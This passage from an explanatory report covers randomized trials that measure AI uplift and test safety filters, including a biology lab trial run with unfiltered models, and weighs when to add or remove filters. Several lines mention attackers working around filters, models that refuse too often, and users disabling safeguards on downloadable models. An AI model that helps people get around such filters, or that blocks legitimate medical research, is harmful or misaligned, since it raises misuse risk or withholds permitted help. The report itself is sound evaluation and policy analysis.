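An uplift study randomizes people's access to an AI system to measure how much it raises their performance on a task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The control group should therefore have ordinary web search, which an attacker would also have.

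These studies are easier to justify to their participants than a secret holdout. The participants are volunteers who know they are in a trial, and the control group goes without the AI rather than without a protection. The main ethical worry is that the researchers might teach someone a dangerous skill and so put bystanders at risk. They can reduce that risk by using harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

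*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no lab experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned each person to have access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models from three companies. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modeled the skills needed to make a virus, and the staff who judged their work didn't know who had access to AI.

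The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had made predictions. On average, they had expected 27% to finish with AI and 12% without it.

With only nine successes, though, the trial couldn't have ruled out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

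The result also depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% when they answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer. These tasks don't require steady hands or the ability to notice when an experiment is going wrong. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

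### What uplift says about a filter

An uplift study shows the most a safety measure could achieve. If unfiltered AI doesn't help beginners with lab work, even a perfect filter can't prevent harm by making that work harder for them. If it does help, a filter is useful only if it blocks that help and people can't get the same help from another company's model.

To test the filter, researchers need a third group that uses filtered AI. In an invented example, 7% of people succeed with the internet alone, 21% with unfiltered AI and 10% with filtered AI, so the AI adds 14 percentage points and the filter removes 11 of them. This result could overstate how well the filter works, because a volunteer who gets a refusal may try something else, while a determined attacker may spend weeks looking for a way around the filter. The company would therefore still need skilled people to attack it.

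Estimating how uplift changes the number of attacks is a further step, and it is currently guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These figures would be consistent if, for example, beginners held back by a lack of lab skills accounted for a quarter of the risk, since multiplying their part by five would double the total (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and no trial can check their estimate.

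A finding of no uplift can also go out of date quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the 2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might find more uplift. A company that had removed its filter because of the original result would have relied on evidence about models its users no longer had.

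### Thirty-three guidelines

Researchers have begun to write standards for these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles:

- **Construct validity:** the outcome measures the thing the researchers want to know about, such as skill, and not something that is merely easy to score.
- **Internal validity:** the AI caused the difference between the groups.
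- **External validity:** the researchers say which people, tasks and systems the result applies to.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** the numbers are strong enough to support the claim.
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** outsiders can see what the researchers did, repeat it and check it.

The strictest guideline lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for new claims that AI causes some effect, because early studies set precedents for a young field and researchers have many chances to pick a favorable analysis. No comparison of success rates in the biology trial would have met this threshold. The lowest p-value among them was 0.025, for one task among people who attended nearly every session.

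A stricter threshold raises the 7.85 in the formula for comparing two rates to about 13.3, so the trial needs 70% more people. For a measure that cuts a harm by 20%, the expected number of extra harms in the control group, which goes without it, rises from 71 to about 120. Under the guidelines, a looser threshold may be acceptable for trials with more than 1,000 people per group and a plan registered in advance. Many A/B tests are large enough, but companies rarely publish their plans.

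A strict threshold also makes it harder to conclude that an AI system is dangerous or that a safety measure works. A company that treats evidence below the threshold as no evidence will tend to protect people too little. The guidelines advise using labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of a pass-or-fail reading. They are offered as a starting point and have not yet been systematically reviewed or piloted.

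Some researchers think that significance is the wrong goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study report, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, and that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The biology trial partly supports this view, because the records of each step and conversation were more informative than the nine successes. But a company eventually has to decide whether to release a model with or without a filter. A detailed description of how ten people used a chatbot may suggest what the filter should block, but it can't show how often the filter will matter.

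### When the control group uses AI anyway

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They described problems that are rarer or absent in drug trials.

A drug stays the same during a trial, but a company can change an AI model partway through without telling anyone. One researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model." The company may have been making its product safer, but the researcher could no longer study the earlier version. If a change reaches everyone in the AI group at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, although it now measures the effect of a changing product. If the change reaches only some of them, the comparison may be wrong. The biology trial deliberately gave people new models as they came out, so its result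 doesn't apply to any single model.

Control groups are also harder to keep away from AI than from an experimental drug, which patients usually can't buy, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Researchers have locked down laptops and blocked websites. They have also offered an "amnesty" in which people can admit to cheating without penalty. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI for the study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

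Some people now refuse to work without AI at all. The online essay *Cyborg evals* quotes a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Between 30% and 50% of the software developers in one of METR's studies had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If these were the tasks where AI helps most, the study would underestimate AI's benefit. Another essay, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, adds that older records of people working without AI are becoming outdated.

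*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who have today's AI with people who have the next version. This is practical, and it leaves nobody without AI. But one of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline moves with each comparison and hides the total change. If each of five new models makes a dangerous task 20% more likely to succeed than the last, no single study looks alarming, but together the models make success about 2.5 times as likely (1.2^5).

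A trial of a safety measure, such as a chatbot filter, has a similar problem. People in the control group can install their own filter, and people assigned the filter can switch to a chatbot without one. Both make the groups more alike, so the filter looks less effective.

### Parachutes

In 2003 two doctors, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell, published a satirical review of randomized trials of parachutes. They found none, and suggested that the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for a trial in which some participants would jump without a parachute.

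Some effects are so large and quick that only the treatment could explain them. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that a randomized control group adds nothing if untreated patients are practically certain to die soon. The article lists an affiliation with ZOLL, which sells defibrillators and so has an interest in the argument, but the logic is sound.

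It is harder to say how large an effect has to be to make randomization unnecessary. In 2007 Paul Glasziou and colleagues proposed comparing the effect with how much patients' conditions normally vary. If someone has been ill for months and recovers within minutes of treatment, the treatment is the obvious explanation, but a recovery is weak evidence if the illness comes and goes anyway. As a rough guide, they suggested that confounding is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference between treated and untreated people.

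The made-up reset button from the start of this report shows why a ratio of ten is a demanding standard. Users stuck in a bubble were ten times as likely as other users to end up in distress, and they were almost six times as common among people who pressed the button as among those who didn't. Even with such severe confounding, if the button had done nothing, 14% of the people who pressed it would have been in distress, compared with 4.1% of the others, a ratio of only 3.4.

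Some AI safety measures do meet the standard. Suppose an image generator is making thousands of fake nude pictures of real people every day, and the number drops to almost none within an hour of the company turning on a filter. Nobody needs a control group to tell that the filter caused the drop, or a trial to establish that such pictures hurt people. Parachute-like effects are mostly effects on what a system produces, and a company could usually have tested for them on copies of the system.

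Effects on people's lives are rarely so dramatic, which is also the usual reply to the parachute argument in medicine. In 2018 Michael Hayes and colleagues looked up medical practices that other writers had compared to parachutes. Researchers had already tested most of them in randomized trials, and fewer than half of those tested had shown a clear benefit. Similarly, before the Boston trial of ECMO for newborn babies, the doctors' own records had made the treatment look more effective than it was.

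In another 2018 satire, researchers ran the parachute trial. They randomly gave 23 people either a parachute or an empty backpack, had them jump from an aircraft parked on the ground, and found no difference in deaths or serious injuries. A trial of a crisis filter that excludes everyone at risk of suicide could be just as uninformative.

### Waiting for proof

If the benefits of most safety measures, unlike those of parachutes, aren't obvious without a trial, governments must decide whether to require a trial before they require a measure. This question was part of a wider argument in 2025 about evidence-based AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report*, published that January, described an "evidence dilemma." Governments may impose useless measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for strong evidence.

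Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did for tobacco companies. They thought the first aim of regulation should be to produce the evidence, for instance by making companies document and report what they know. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who defended evidence-based policy in *Science* that year, also wanted policies that generate evidence. The two groups disagreed mainly about what to do while evidence is missing.

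The harm caused by delaying a safety measure for a trial depends on who has to wait. The invented app described earlier has 100 million users, 1 in 10,000 of whom suffer a particular harm each year, and the measure cuts that harm by 20%. If a government requires a year-long trial with 3.5 million people in each group before anyone else can have the measure, about 1,930 people suffer harm that it would have prevented. Only about 70 of them are in the control group, and the rest are outside the trial, waiting for the result. If the company instead launches the measure for everyone outside the control group, only those 70 are harmed for lack of it.

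If the measure backfires, launching first worsens the prospects of 96.5 million people instead of 3.5 million, so it is the better choice only when the measure seems more likely to help than to hurt. A mistake may also be harder to discover if the law requires the measure, as New York's does for reminders that a chatbot isn't human.

Trials are also slow compared with AI development. In an article published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the biology trial describes its lessons. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four leading AI models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The article proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. It also advises companies to build safety measures before a trial shows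 they are urgent, because a good filter can take months to develop. Using a filter early also shows a company which harmless scientific questions it wrongly blocks.

When a danger may grow quickly, it seems right for a company to start building a filter before it has proof of uplift. But the company does need some evidence before it accepts serious drawbacks, such as refusing to help thousands of medical researchers.

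Insisting on a trial, however weak, can also leave people knowing less. *Much ado about something*, a contribution to a debate about COVID-19 research, argues that weak trials of measures such as masks can add to the uncertainty, because many people treat any randomized trial as robust. Sometimes no feasible trial can answer the question. In the case of a filter that blocks weapons advice, a government might do better to admit this than to commission a trial too small to find anything and then treat the result as reassuring.

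### Taking a measure away

Removing a safety measure may not need the same proof as adding one. Suppose a filter annoys people whether or not it works, but if it works, it prevents a harm ten times as bad as the annoyance. The filter is worth having if there is more than a 10% chance that it works, whether or not it is already running. A company that has it running therefore shouldn't remove it until its confidence that the filter works falls below 10%.

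On this reasoning, the standard of proof should depend on how bad each mistake would be, not on which version came first. A company could drop a break reminder after a good trial finds no benefit, because little is at stake, but it should keep a weapons filter on much weaker evidence of benefit. Under the same rule, companies should not keep a useless or harmful measure just because it is already in place.

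There are still reasons to be more suspicious of removals. People may have come to rely on a measure. For example, parents may have let a child use an app because of it. The company often gains from a removal through lower costs or more use, so it has a motive to interpret unclear evidence as supporting removal. A measure that works can also look unnecessary. If a filter has stopped every dangerous answer for two years, the company's records will show no harm from such answers, just as they would if nobody had asked a dangerous question.

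To justify removing a safety measure, a company should therefore decide beforehand how much extra harm it could accept, then run a trial to show that the true increase is very probably smaller. Researchers call this a non-inferiority trial. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, especially in a small trial. For a harm that affects 1 person in 100, ruling out an increase of a tenth would take about 155,000 people in each group, though none of them would lose anything if the measure really is useless.

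A company that can't run such a trial can at least keep the removal reversible. METR's article points out that a company can tighten the safety measures on a model it runs itself if a later study finds a problem, and that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. But once a company has published a model for anyone to download, any user can switch off the safety measures, and the company can't restore them on those copies.
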